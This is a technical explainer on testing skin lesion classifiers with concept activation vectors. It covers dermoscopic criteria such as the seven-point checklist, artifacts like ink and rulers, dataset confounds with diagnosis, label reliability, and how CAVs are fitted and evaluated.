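# Testing skin lesion classifiers with concept activation vectors for dermoscopic criteria and image artifacts

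## Dermoscopic criteria, melanoma classifiers and the idea of a concept test

Melanoma is a cancer of the skin's pigment-producing cells. Simple surgery can cure it at an early stage, but an early melanoma often resembles a harmless mole, or nevus. Researchers were training neural networks to tell the two apart as early as 1994 (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018, *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*), and such networks now reach high accuracy on standard image collections. A concept activation vector (CAV) test measures whether a trained network's score for melanoma responds to a visual feature that a person has named and illustrated with example images. The feature can be a sign that dermatologists use in diagnosis, or something with no bearing on the disease, such as a ruler or an ink mark.

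### Dermoscopy and the seven-point checklist

Dermatologists examine pigmented lesions through a dermatoscope, a handheld magnifier with its own light. Polarised light or a film of fluid on the skin removes the surface reflection, making deeper layers visible. *Skin Lesion Analysis toward Melanoma Detection* (2016), which describes a public contest for lesion-analysis software, reports that dermoscopy improves accuracy by about 50% over the naked eye, to an absolute accuracy of 75% to 84%. Clinicians without expertise do not benefit from using the instrument.

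Much of that expertise lies in recognising dermoscopic criteria, the structures and colour patterns that doctors use in diagnosis. Of the several schemes for scoring these criteria, the seven-point checklist, which Giuseppe Argenziano and colleagues published in 1998, matters most here because researchers later used it to label a large image collection. According to *Seven Point Checklist*, by De Rosa, Russo and colleagues, Argenziano's group studied 117 melanomas and 225 atypical nevi and picked seven criteria that often accompany melanoma. For each criterion, they calculated an odds ratio, which compares the odds of melanoma in lesions with the criterion to the odds in lesions without it. The three criteria with a ratio above 5 are "major" and count two points each; the other four are "minor" and count one each.

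The descriptions below combine those of De Rosa and colleagues with those in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Lucieri, Malik and colleagues, 2020), which follows the terminology of the International Society of Dermoscopy.

| Criterion | Points | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 2 (major) | Pigmented lines form a grid of uneven colour, thickness and spacing. |
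| Blue-whitish veil | 2 (major) | A structureless blue patch lies under a whitish haze, as if behind ground glass. |
| Atypical vascular pattern | 2 (major) | Blood vessels show up as dots or as irregular lines. |
| Irregular streaks | 1 (minor) | Brown-black lines project from the lesion's edge at uneven intervals. |
| Irregular dots and globules | 1 (minor) | Small dots or larger rounded spots of pigment lie scattered without symmetry. |
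| Irregular blotches | 1 (minor) | Dark areas without inner structure spread unevenly over the lesion; later papers often call this "pigmentation". |
| Regression structures | 1 (minor) | White, scar-like areas or fine blue-grey dots appear within the lesion. |

A lesion is suspicious if it scores 3 or more points, which takes at least one major and one minor criterion, or three minor ones. In one worked example from De Rosa and colleagues, a lesion with an atypical network (2 points), brown-black blotches (1) and an area of regression (1) scores 4, and the pathologist found a melanoma one millimetre thick. With the threshold at 3, the 1998 checklist flagged 95% of the melanomas (its sensitivity) and cleared 75% of the benign lesions (its specificity).

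Those figures did not hold for less obvious lesions. *New Trends in Dermoscopy to Minimize the Risk of Missing Melanoma* (Lallas, Apalla and Chaidemenos, 2012) cites ten years of surveillance of high-risk patients in which 38% of melanomas scored below 3 points. Lallas and colleagues attribute this to the early schemes having been developed from clear-cut melanomas and moles that already worried a doctor. Dermatologists now also screen ordinary-looking moles with the dermatoscope, and they see melanomas whose structures have not fully developed. In 2011 Argenziano and colleagues therefore lowered the threshold for removing a lesion from 3 points to 1, so that any single criterion suffices. De Rosa and colleagues report a sensitivity of 85% to 93% and a specificity of 45% to 48% for the revised rule. A lower threshold cannot flag fewer melanomas on the same set of images, so the apparent fall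 in sensitivity from 95% must come from a different and harder set of lesions.

Even the revised checklist does not fully describe what melanoma looks like. Lallas and colleagues also report a study of 63 melanomas that were found because they changed between visits. Of these, 56 showed no evidence of melanoma by the standard criteria. A classifier could therefore detect a real sign of disease that is missing from the checklist, so departing from the checklist is not necessarily a fault.

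### From image to activations to logit

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, the colour values of its pixels. The network passes these through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple non-linear rule, for instance setting negative results to zero. The numbers a layer produces for an image are that layer's activations. In the convolutional networks common in this field, early layers respond to edges and colours, and later ones to larger and more complex patterns.

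Suppose a layer produces 512 numbers at each position of a 10-by-10 grid. Each image then has 51,200 activations, which we can treat as the coordinates of a single point in a space of 51,200 dimensions. Images that the network processes in similar ways are close together in that space.

The final layer combines its inputs into one raw score, called a logit, for each diagnosis. A fixed formula then converts the logits to probabilities. In a classifier with two possible answers, a logit of $z$ gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of 2 means 88%. Concept tests use the logit because a probability near 0 or 1 hardly changes, even when the logit is still changing.

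During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the classifier's weights so that the correct diagnosis gets a higher score. The adjustment favours any pattern that goes with the diagnosis in the training images, whether it is a blue veil in the lesion or blue ink from a surgeon's pen.

### Why accuracy does not reveal the cue

Pen marks are a real case, since doctors often mark a suspicious lesion with gentian violet, a purple-blue dye, before they remove it. Winkler and colleagues, in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), tested how such marks affect a convolutional network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. They photographed 130 lesions (107 benign nevi and 23 melanomas) first without ink and then with it. They also cropped the images to remove the ink.

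The network had a sensitivity of 95.7% and a specificity of 84.1% on the unmarked images. With ink beside the same lesions, sensitivity rose to 100% and specificity fell to 45.8%. The network mistook 17 of the 107 nevi for melanoma without ink and 58 with it. Differences between moles cannot explain the change, since both sets of images showed the same lesions. The sensitivity estimates are imprecise because there were only 23 melanomas, but the confidence intervals for the two specificities are far apart.

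The area under the curve (AUC), a common summary of accuracy, would have understated the problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion, and it fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, which many readers would still consider good. The ink pushed the scores of many nevi past the cut-off for melanoma but left most of the ranking intact. Winkler and colleagues suggest that markings had been more frequent on the melanomas in the training images, which would have made ink a useful predictor there. Cropping cut the false alarms to 3, fewer than the 17 on the untouched photographs. The surrounding skin may also have affected the score, or the network may have done better when the lesion filled more of the frame.

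Ink is an artifact, meaning something in the image that is part of neither the lesion nor the skin. Rulers, band-aids and the dark frame that some dermatoscopes leave around a picture are also artifacts. An auditor, meaning anyone who examines a finished classifier, needs to check both whether it uses clinical criteria and whether it uses artifacts, since it may use both. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of five dermatology classifiers by DeGrave and colleagues, which found that the classifiers used the lesion's pigmentation patterns, as dermatologists do, but also the photograph's colour balance and the texture of the background skin. Skin texture does not fit neatly into either category because it is part of the patient but not of the lesion, so an auditor who checks only lists of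 criteria and artifacts would miss it.

Researchers can easily test the effect of ink directly by photographing a lesion before and after drawing on the skin. But they can't add a dermoscopic criterion such as a blue-whitish veil to a patient's mole, or remove one. Rahman and colleagues instead generate artificial images in which a criterion grows stronger or weaker. The concept test changes the network's internal activations rather than the images.

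### The concept test in outline

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which appeared at a machine learning conference in 2018, introduced the method and named it TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". The standard example tests how much a network's zebra score depends on stripes. The user defines "striped" with a collection of striped pictures, so the concept needs no formal description and doesn't have to be one of the network's labels.

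When the blue-whitish veil is the feature under test, the auditor collects a concept set of images that show a veil and a contrast set of images that do not. The trained network processes both sets, and the auditor records the activations at one chosen layer, so that each image becomes a point in that layer's activation space. If the layer carries information about veils, the two sets of points will tend to occupy different regions, and a linear classifier can find the flat boundary that best separates them. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the veil side.

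The auditor then takes a group of target images with a single diagnosis, usually melanoma, and checks whether a very small step from each image's activations along the vector would raise the melanoma logit. If it would for most of the images, and if directions fitted to random groups of images do not have the same effect, the auditor has evidence that the classifier's melanoma score responds to whatever the vector represents. The vector captures any difference between the two sets of images used to fit it, and the veil may not be the only one.

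The procedure requires no retraining, but it needs access to the network's activations and gradients, which a manufacturer may not provide. It can work from few examples. Kim and colleagues used 30 search-engine pictures per concept to test a network's recognition of dumbbells, and found that arms were more important to it than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier work in which a network's synthetic picture of a dumbbell included an arm holding it.

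Their one medical example concerned diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade from 0 to 4 on photographs of the retina. For grade 4, the network was sensitive to the signs that doctors associate with that grade. For grade 1, it was also sensitive to a kind of aneurysm typical of grade 2, and it often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. The test suggested a plausible explanation for a known error, but Kim and colleagues did not alter the network to see whether the error went away.

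Lucieri and colleagues applied concept-based explanation to skin lesion classifiers in 2020, to their knowledge for the first time, and found the results largely in line with the medical literature. A picture of striped cloth can serve as an example of stripes, but a pigment network exists only as part of a lesion, so they had to choose examples differently and used whole dermoscopic images that experts had annotated for each criterion. These images also show the lesion's other features and anything else in the frame.

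The older and more common tool is the heat map, or saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the score for one image. It does not identify what those pixels show. Within a lesion, a veil, a pigment network and regression structures can overlap, so a bright patch on the map may correspond to any of them. For ink beside the lesion, location is enough, and the heat maps that Winkler and colleagues made did point to the markings. Kim and colleagues tested how well people read heat maps. They trained neural networks on pictures with captions printed on them, worked out whether each network relied more on the picture or the caption, and showed heat maps to 50 people. The participants answered correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

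### The image collections

Four collections supply most of the images for this work. Derm7pt, which Kawahara et al. released as the *7-point criteria evaluation Database*, contains over 2,000 clinical and dermoscopic images from 1,011 lesion cases, labelled with the diagnosis and all seven checklist criteria. PH2 contains 200 dermoscopic images, 160 of nevi and 40 of melanomas, with detailed expert annotations of colours and structures. HAM10000 contains 10,015 dermoscopic images in seven diagnostic classes, from a hospital department in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland. The ISIC archive, run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, pools many databases, including HAM10000, and has provided the images for public classification contests such as ISIC 2017 and ISIC 2020. Researchers train classifiers on HAM10000 and the ISIC archive, whose labels are mostly diagnoses.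 An auditor who needs examples of a particular criterion usually has to find them in Derm7pt or PH2.

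## Choosing images that show a criterion or an artifact

A concept activation vector captures any difference between the two sets of images used to compute it, so the choice of images determines what the test measures. Few example images are available for dermoscopic criteria. Lucieri and colleagues took theirs from all 200 PH2 images and the 823 Derm7pt images that show a melanoma or a nevus, and counted the images with each criterion. Subtracting the lesions with a pigment network from the total gives the number without one.

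| Criterion | Derm7pt (823 images) | PH2 (200 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pigment network | 335 | 84 |
| Atypical pigment network | 216 | 116 |
| No pigment network | 272 | 0 |
| Regular streaks | 96 | no separate label |
| Irregular streaks | 237 | no separate label |
| Streaks of either kind | 333 | 30 |
| Regular dots and globules | 300 | 54 |
| Irregular dots and globules | 390 | 59 |
| Regression structures | 233 | 25 |
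| Blue-whitish veil | 182 | 36 |

The table omits two checklist criteria, the atypical vascular pattern and irregular blotches. Derm7pt has labels for both, but Lucieri and colleagues did not test them. PH2 has no labels for either, but it does record two properties that the checklist lacks, asymmetry and the number of colours.

The rarer kind of image limits the size of a balanced set. An auditor who wants equal numbers of PH2 images with and without regression has 25 of each, and needs to hold some back to test the fitted boundary. Lucieri and colleagues balanced their sets by removing images from the larger group. Many of the PH2 criteria were then hardly easier to separate than random groups of images, which they attributed to the small number of examples.

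### What to contrast the criterion with

Derm7pt offers at least three contrasts for its 216 images of an atypical pigment network: lesions with a typical network, lesions with no network, and random lesions. Each contrast produces a different vector, and a positive result means something different for each.

If the contrast set shows typical networks, both sets contain a grid of pigmented lines and are meant to differ in how uneven the grid is. This contrast comes closest to what a dermatologist means by the criterion, but the difference is subtle, which makes the vector harder to fit.

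If the contrast images show no pigment network, the vector for atypical network represents the presence of lines as well as their unevenness. A classifier that responds to any pigment network would then test positive for atypical network. A classifier might also lower its melanoma score for the lines, because a typical network normally indicates a nevus, and raise it for their unevenness. The test would then measure only the net effect. This contrast is not possible with PH2, because all of its lesions are labeled as having a typical or atypical network.

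Random lesions are the easiest contrast set to collect, but they make the concept vector hardest to interpret. About a quarter of the 823 Derm7pt lesions have an atypical network, so a random contrast set for that criterion will include lesions that show it, which blurs the boundary between the two sets. The vector then represents whatever distinguishes lesions with an atypical network from the average lesion, including how often they are melanomas.

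Lucieri and colleagues define the contrast set as images without the concept. For an atypical pigment network, that set can contain images with a typical network, images with no network, or both. They fit separate vectors for any network, a typical network and an atypical network, so a reader can at least compare the three results. The choice is simpler for a blue-whitish veil or regression structures because the labels record only presence or absence.

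### When the criterion stands in for the diagnosis

Doctors use these criteria because they are associated with melanoma, which also makes them awkward to test. In *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2026) calculated the percentage of melanomas among images with each criterion, using all 1,011 Derm7pt cases. Melanomas make up 61% of the 251 images with irregular streaks, 62% of the 195 with a veil and 60% of the 230 with an atypical network, compared with 24.9% of the whole collection.

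Irregular streaks, for example, appear in 251 Derm7pt images, of which about 153 (61%) are melanomas. The dataset has 252 melanomas in all, so about 99 of the other 760 images (13%) are melanomas. An auditor who draws 100 images at random from each group will have roughly 61 melanomas in the concept set and 13 in the contrast set.

The auditor then passes both sets through a network trained to separate melanomas from other lesions. Its later layers are likely to represent that distinction clearly, perhaps more clearly than they represent streaks. The linear classifier that produces the vector will use any difference that helps it separate the two sets. If it ignored streaks and sorted the images perfectly by diagnosis, it would still classify 61 concept images and 87 contrast images correctly, which is 74% of the total and looks like a respectable fit.

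If most of the images chosen to show irregular streaks are melanomas and most of the comparison images are not, the concept vector points from "not melanoma" to "melanoma". A small step along it will usually raise the melanoma logit, because the rest of the network computes the logit from this difference. The auditor would then report that the classifier responds to irregular streaks, even if it does not respond to them at all.

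Comparing a concept vector with random directions does not show whether the vector represents a criterion or the diagnosis. Lucieri and colleagues fitted their random directions to ISIC images with random labels, leaving out melanomas and nevi so that the images would rarely contain the criteria under test. These directions therefore cannot capture the difference between melanomas and nevi, and a vector that represents either a criterion or the diagnosis can outperform them. Using equal numbers of images with and without the criterion does not help either, because it leaves the mix of diagnoses in each set unchanged.

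The remedy is to match the diagnoses across the two sets of images. The table below shows how many images Derm7pt has for this. The numbers are approximate because they come from rounded percentages reported by Nápoles and colleagues.

| Criterion | Melanomas with it | Melanomas without it | Other lesions with it | Other lesions without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular streaks | 153 | 99 | 98 | 661 |
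| Blue-whitish veil | 121 | 131 | 74 | 685 |
| Atypical pigment network | 138 | 114 | 92 | 667 |

An auditor can draw the images with and without a criterion from a single diagnosis. For irregular streaks, melanomas provide at most 99 images for each set, which leaves more than half of the 251 streak images unused. The other lesions provide at most 98 for each set. Streaks in a nevus may also be fainter or shorter than streaks in a melanoma, so a vector fitted to nevi may not represent streaks in the melanomas on which the auditor wants to measure the response.

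Matching loses fewer images. The auditor pairs each image in the concept set with a contrast image of the same diagnosis, melanoma or other, so that both sets contain the same proportion of melanomas. For irregular streaks, this gives about 99 melanoma pairs and 98 others, and loses only 54 of the 251 images. For the veil, it loses none. The other lesions include seborrheic keratoses as well as nevi, so matching on the exact diagnosis would lose somewhat more images.

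Matching images by diagnosis does not control for the other criteria, which tend to occur together. Of the 195 Derm7pt images with a veil, 159 also show irregular dots and globules. Of the 251 with irregular streaks, 134 (53%) also have an atypical network, compared with 96 of the other 760 images (13%). A vector for streaks may therefore partly represent an atypical network, even within melanomas. Matching on the other six criteria too would remove this problem, but Derm7pt is too small. Nápoles and colleagues found 305 combinations of the seven criteria among its 1,011 images, an average of about three images per combination.

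### How reliable the labels are

All these counts assume that the labels are correct. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022) had five dermatologists judge the same 200 images, about half of them melanomas, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa. This statistic corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

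Here $P_o$ is the share of judgements on which the observers agreed and $P_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa was 0.47 for regression, 0.45 for streaks, 0.42 for an atypical network, 0.38 for irregular globules, 0.37 for both irregular vessels and irregular blotches, and 0.35 for the blue-white veil, the lowest of the checklist criteria in this study. If two dermatologists each mark a veil in 20% of images, which is close to its share in Derm7pt, a kappa of 0.35 means that when one marks a veil, the other agrees only 48% of the time. However, Lucieri and colleagues cite earlier work that rated the veil the most useful single sign of melanoma.

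The sample came from one hospital, and two of the five observers had less than five years' experience with dermoscopy, so specialists might do better, though other studies don't suggest that they do much better. Carrera Álvarez (2016), in *Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma*, also concluded that agreement on most individual criteria was poor among participants with varied experience. In *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, experts agreed least on dots and globules and most on network structures and vessels. The order of the criteria differs between studies, so an auditor can't simply pick one that is known to be reliable. Pooling untrained people's answers may be a way to get more labels, since in the same study the pooled answers agreed well with those of the experts.

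Random labelling errors make the two sets more alike and weaken the vector, but errors correlated with the diagnosis do more harm. A dermatologist who already suspects melanoma may be more likely to call a pigment network atypical, so the label partly reflects the suspected diagnosis. Matching the two sets cannot fully correct this, because the concept set would still contain more of the lesions that looked suspicious.

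Nápoles and colleagues grouped the Derm7pt images by their full seven-criterion profile and checked whether all the images in each group had the same diagnosis, melanoma or not. Of the 305 profiles, 50 included both melanomas and other lesions. These 50 profiles cover 306 images, or 30.3% of the collection, and 136 of the 252 melanomas. A rule that uses only the seven labels can't distinguish the melanomas from the other lesions within a profile, so the best possible rule of this kind would classify 92.1% of the collection correctly.

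The 30.3% figure may include correctly labeled lesions. Two lesions can truly share all seven labels and still be different diseases, particularly as the checklist leaves out much of what a dermatologist sees. But some of the conflicts look like mistakes. In one pair, a seborrheic keratosis and a melanoma are both labeled as having hairpin-shaped vessels and none of the other criteria. Nápoles and colleagues, however, saw irregular pigment spread across the melanoma, as well as irregular linear vessels. They leave the final judgement to dermatologists.

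They also offer a cleaned collection of 705 images without the conflicting profiles, for training networks that predict the criteria first and then derive the diagnosis from those alone. This collection would be poorly suited to a concept test because it leaves out almost half of the images with irregular streaks. The removed images include lesions that show signs of melanoma but are not melanomas, which an auditor needs to separate the criterion from the diagnosis.

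### Labels made by a model

With so few expert labels available, some researchers train a network on Derm7pt to recognise the seven criteria and then use it to label a larger collection. These pseudo-labels are scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion. Rahman and colleagues generated them for all 33,126 images of ISIC 2020. To fit their concept vectors, they took the 10% of their training images that scored highest for a criterion and drew sets of 100 from those. The top 10% contained 452 images, or 410 when they restricted the search to benign lesions to hold the diagnosis fixed, so they had enough images to draw from.

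However, an image can rank high for a criterion without showing it. The median veil score in ISIC 2020 was 0.0004, and only 41 of the 33,126 images reached 0.5. At most 41 of the 452 images in the top tenth can therefore score 0.5 or more, so by the model's own scores a veil is unlikely in at least nine in ten of the "veil" examples. Thirteen of the 41 images are melanomas, which leaves even fewer examples among benign lesions.

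Rahman and colleagues showed what such a set contains instead by comparing the top and bottom quarters of the veil scores. The two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil score itself, but by 1.22 in the score for vascular structures and by 1.12, in the opposite direction, in the score for pigment network. A vector fitted to these groups would have represented vessels and missing pigment networks more than veils.

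They matched images on everything they could measure. For each image with a high score on the chosen criterion, they looked for one with a low score, the same diagnosis and similar scores on the other six criteria, and they dropped the image if nothing was close enough. The resulting pairs differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the chosen criterion and by no more than 0.158 in any other. They made these pairs to train classifiers with a known cue, but an auditor can build concept sets in the same way.

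Matching produced few pairs. Repeating it with a second model's scores on 4,518 training images yielded 154 pairs for pigment network, 190 for vascular structures, 109 for pigmentation and only 37 for regression, which was below the minimum of 50 set beforehand. The pairs were also balanced only on the scores used to match them. When the other model scored them, they differed by up to 0.90 standard deviations in another criterion. An auditor who checks the balance with the same model that made the pairs will therefore overestimate it.

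Pseudo-labels also contain the model's mistakes. Rahman and colleagues checked their second model against the expert labels in PH2, using the AUC for distinguishing images with a criterion from images without it. The AUC was between 0.84 and 0.92 for streaks, regression and veil, and 0.70 for atypical dots and globules. For an atypical against a typical network it was 0.58, barely better than chance, so this model's labels could not support the contrast closest to the clinical criterion. Both of their models learned from Derm7pt, where the criteria correlate with melanoma and with one another, and a network may well learn to rely on those correlations. If it does, the larger collection provides more images but no independent evidence of what a criterion looks like.

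### Photographs that already contain an artifact

Artifacts are easier to label, since no one needs dermatological training to recognise a ruler. The difficulty is finding them. ISIC 2019, a contest collection of 25,331 images that includes HAM10000, comes without artifact labels. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, used concept activation vectors themselves to speed up the search. They begin with a few images known to contain the artifact, fit a vector $h$, and give every other image $x$ the score

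$$s = h^{\top} a(x)$$

where $a(x)$ stands for the image's activations. The score is high for images that lie far along the vector. A person looks through the highest-scoring images, corrects the labels and fits the vector again.

This procedure found rulers in images that nobody had marked as having one, so a contrast set of supposedly clean images can contain them too. It finds rulers that the network represents similarly to the first few examples, and it can miss faint or unusual ones.

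From these labels, *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) reports 184 images with a band-aid and 260 with a ruler. It also reports the Pearson correlation between artifacts and diagnoses, which is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always occur together. The correlation was 0.18 between rulers and melanoma, 0.22 between red colour and nevus, and 0.16 between light reflections and benign keratosis. Pahde and colleagues report that band-aids appear mostly beside benign lesions, while rulers and skin markers appear mostly beside malignant ones.

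A correlation of 0.18 is high for a rare feature. Suppose that 260 of about 24,500 images show a ruler and that 18% of all the images are melanomas, roughly the share in ISIC 2019. Even if every ruler image showed a melanoma, the correlation would be only about 0.22. A correlation of 0.18 means that about 85% of the ruler images are melanomas, so the diagnosis confound is stronger for this ruler set than for irregular streaks in Derm7pt.

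These rulers may not be typical of rulers in the archive. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) gives a rough count in which 13% of cancerous and 5% of benign ISIC images contained some sort of measure. At those rates, if 18% of images were cancerous, only a little over a third of the images with a ruler would be. The two figures come from different releases and rely on different definitions, so they need not agree. But Pahde and colleagues concentrated on melanoma images when they looked for unusual behaviour in their network, which may have led them to rulers beside melanomas first.

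Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) published a much larger set of labels in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*. They went through ISIC 2019 and made masks, black-and-white images that show which pixels belong to an artifact. They found 9,187 images with vignetting (dark corners or a dark circular frame), 3,445 with ruler marks and 621 with ink. Annotators drew the ink and vignetting masks by hand, and two or three reviewers checked them. A neural network made the ruler and hair masks, and people corrected them where they saw a need, so the ruler labels are probably less certain than the ink labels. Hair and rulers also share one type of mask file, so an auditor who wants only rulers will have to separate the two.

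The gap between the ruler counts of 260 and 3,445 matters most for the contrast set. If the larger count is right, an auditor who treated every image without a ruler label in the smaller set as free of rulers would be wrong about roughly one in eight of those images. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since Pahde and colleagues label rulers with a piano-like pattern as a separate class. Wegley and colleagues do not break their counts down by diagnosis, but they name each mask after the original image, so an auditor can look up the diagnoses and match images on them.

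Matching is easy here because clean images are plentiful. With 260 ruler images, about 85% of them melanomas, an auditor has some 220 melanomas with a ruler and can choose matches from thousands without one. The set would have only about 40 benign lesions with a ruler. Matching on the clinic may also be worthwhile, because ISIC 2019 pools images from several centres. If one of them uses a dermatoscope that leaves a dark frame, a vector for vignetting may also capture that centre's lighting and patients.

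### Adding an artifact to the same image

An artifact, unlike a pigment network, can be added to any photograph. The auditor copies a set of clean images and inserts the artifact into each copy. Both sets then show the same lesions, with the same diagnoses, skin and lighting, so matching could not balance them better.

Rane and colleagues inserted two artifacts into ISIC 2019 images, a dark circle like the view through a microscope lens and a timestamp. They first removed the 795 images that already had a natural lens circle, so they knew exactly which images contained one. Pahde and colleagues describe a way to paste real artifacts onto clean images. They compute a heat map of the pixels that contribute to an image's score on the artifact vector, turn it into a mask and use the mask to cut out the artifact. When they tested this on the lens circle, the heat map covered mainly the edge, so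 the cut-out may be incomplete. The hand-drawn ink masks of Wegley and colleagues could be used in place of masks made from a heat map.

Inserting an artifact removes the confound only if the auditor compares each altered image with its original. In both of these studies, the researchers added the lens circle only to melanoma images, to train networks that would use it as a shortcut. Comparing the images that have the circle with all the others would therefore confound the circle with the diagnosis again. Rane and colleagues report a correlation of 0.30 between the circle and melanoma when a tenth of the melanomas had one, and 0.94 when nine tenths did.

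Inserted artifacts can look different from real ones. A pasted ruler may have hard edges, cast no shadow and be sharper than the skin beneath it. A drawn circle may look nearly the same in every copy, whereas real dermatoscopes leave frames of many sizes and shades. The vector could then represent traces of editing, and a classifier that relies on real rulers might not respond to it. Photographing the same lesions with and without ink, as Winkler and colleagues did for 130 lesions, avoids this problem, but few auditors have patients to photograph.

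A practical compromise is to fit the vector on edited pairs and then test it on natural images. Pahde and colleagues judge their vectors by how well the vectors rank unseen images with an artifact above images without it, and this measure also works here. If a vector fitted to pasted rulers also ranks images with real rulers above ruler-free images of the same diagnosis, the editing probably hasn't distorted the vector much.

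Dermoscopic criteria have no equally clean pair. Rahman and colleagues came closest with a generator that can strengthen one criterion while keeping the random starting pattern and the other settings the same. But when they strengthened pigmentation, their second model's pigmentation score rose by 3.2 standard deviations and its veil score by 7.2. The generator was trained on pseudo-labels in which criteria occur together, and it also changed them together.

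## Fitting the concept direction and choosing the layer

The auditor computes the concept vector from the concept set and the contrast set. This requires choosing a layer, a formula for the direction and a way to treat position in the image, and any of these choices can reverse the result.

### From two sets of images to one vector

The auditor first decides whether to flatten or average the grid of activations that a convolutional layer produces. If the layer produces 512 numbers (one per "channel") at each of 100 positions, flattening gives a list of 51,200 numbers and preserves where in the image each value arose, while averaging each channel over the 100 positions leaves 512 numbers and discards location. Rahman and colleagues averaged the activations in their own implementation, whereas the software library Captum flattens them by default.

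A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. It gives an image with activations $a$ the score

$$s(a) = w^{\top}a + b$$

and assigns the image to the concept set if the score is positive. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until as many images as possible fall on the correct side. Moving along the boundary, where the score is zero, does not change the score, so $w$ is perpendicular to it, and dividing $w$ by its length gives the CAV, $v$. The usual choice of classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest images on either side. Logistic regression is a common alternative.

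The concept sensitivity of an image is $g^{\top}v$, where $g$ is the gradient of the melanoma logit with respect to the layer's activations and $v$ is the CAV. It is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move along the CAV. If the auditor averaged the activations over positions before fitting the CAV, a step along it adds the same amounts at every position, so Rahman and colleagues sum the gradient over positions before multiplying by $v$.

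### What the accuracy of the fit means

Accuracy on the training images is uninformative here because, with 200 images and 51,200 activations per image, a flat boundary can separate the two sets however the auditor assigns images to them. This remains true when the activations are averaged down to 512. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that logistic regression classified every training image correctly for all 148 concepts tested. The auditor therefore holds back some images and measures accuracy on those. If the held-back images are split evenly between the two sets, guessing gives 50%.

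The held-out sets are usually small. Rahman and colleagues held back a quarter of each set of 100, leaving about 50 test images. A classifier that guessed would score between 36% and 64% in 95% of such tests, so a single accuracy of 60% is weak evidence that the classifier does better than chance. Repeating the fit with new random images gives a steadier average, although the runs are not independent if they share images.

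CAVs for dermoscopic criteria tend to have low accuracy. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma in ISIC 2019 images, then fitted CAVs for 12 clinical features labelled in Derm7pt, using 70 images per feature. Held-out accuracy was 50% to 65% with random contrast images and 60% to 75% when the contrast images lacked the feature. CAVs for rulers, dark corners and dark borders had 80% to 90% accuracy.

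A network may represent the criterion even when the CAV's accuracy is low. If a fifth of the labels in each set are wrong, even a perfect direction will reach only 80%. If a quarter of the contrast images show the criterion, the maximum is about 87%. The layer may also represent the criterion in a way that a flat boundary can't separate, or there may be too few examples to find the right boundary. In all these cases the vector represents the criterion poorly, and its sensitivity is hard to interpret. In their experiments on synthetic and everyday images, Nicolson and colleagues concentrated on CAVs with at least 90% accuracy, a threshold that none of their dermoscopic CAVs met.

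High accuracy in separating concept examples from other images shows that the concept can be read from the layer's activations, but not that the lesion classifier uses it. This accuracy depends only on the activations at that layer, not on the later layers that turn them into a logit. For example, a network can encode the colour of an ink mark in many layers without using it in the diagnosis.

Rane and colleagues showed that a concept can score as important even when the lesion classifier does not rely on it. Their classifier had never seen an artificial lens circle during training, so the circle's importance should have been zero. They audited the classifier on sets of images in which an increasing share of the melanomas had the circle. One method they tested scores a concept by how well a linear classifier can detect it from the layer's activations. With this method, the circle's share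 of the total importance, which was divided among nine artifacts and nine diagnoses, rose with its correlation with melanoma and reached 12%.

Software can also report the wrong accuracy. Rahman and colleagues found that Captum 0.9.0 gave a mean accuracy of 0.500 over 2,080 CAVs, and also 0.5 for a toy example with two perfectly separable sets. The linear classifier outputs one number per image, and the sign of that number indicates the set. Version 0.9.0 instead used the position of the largest entry in a list containing only that number. That position is always the first, so every image was put in the same set, and the reported accuracy was that set's share of the held-out images. The current Captum code adds the negative of the number as a second entry before comparing the two. The fault did not affect the CAVs, so an auditor can keep them and recompute the accuracy.

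### The weight vector and the pattern

The weight vector is the combination of activations that best separates the two sets. A sensitivity test needs the direction in which the activations change when the concept appears, and this may be quite different from the weight vector. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose estimating that direction directly and call the result a pattern.

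Let $t_i$ be 1 if image $i$ shows the concept and 0 if it does not. The weight vector is easiest to write down for ridge regression, a linear classifier that minimises squared errors over the $n$ images:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(t_i - w^{\top}a_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The term with $\lambda$ penalises large weights. The pattern $h$ is the covariance between activations and labels, divided by the variance of the labels, which for two sets reduces to the difference between their mean activations:

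$$h = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a,t)}{\sigma_t^2} = \bar a_{\text{concept}} - \bar a_{\text{contrast}}$$

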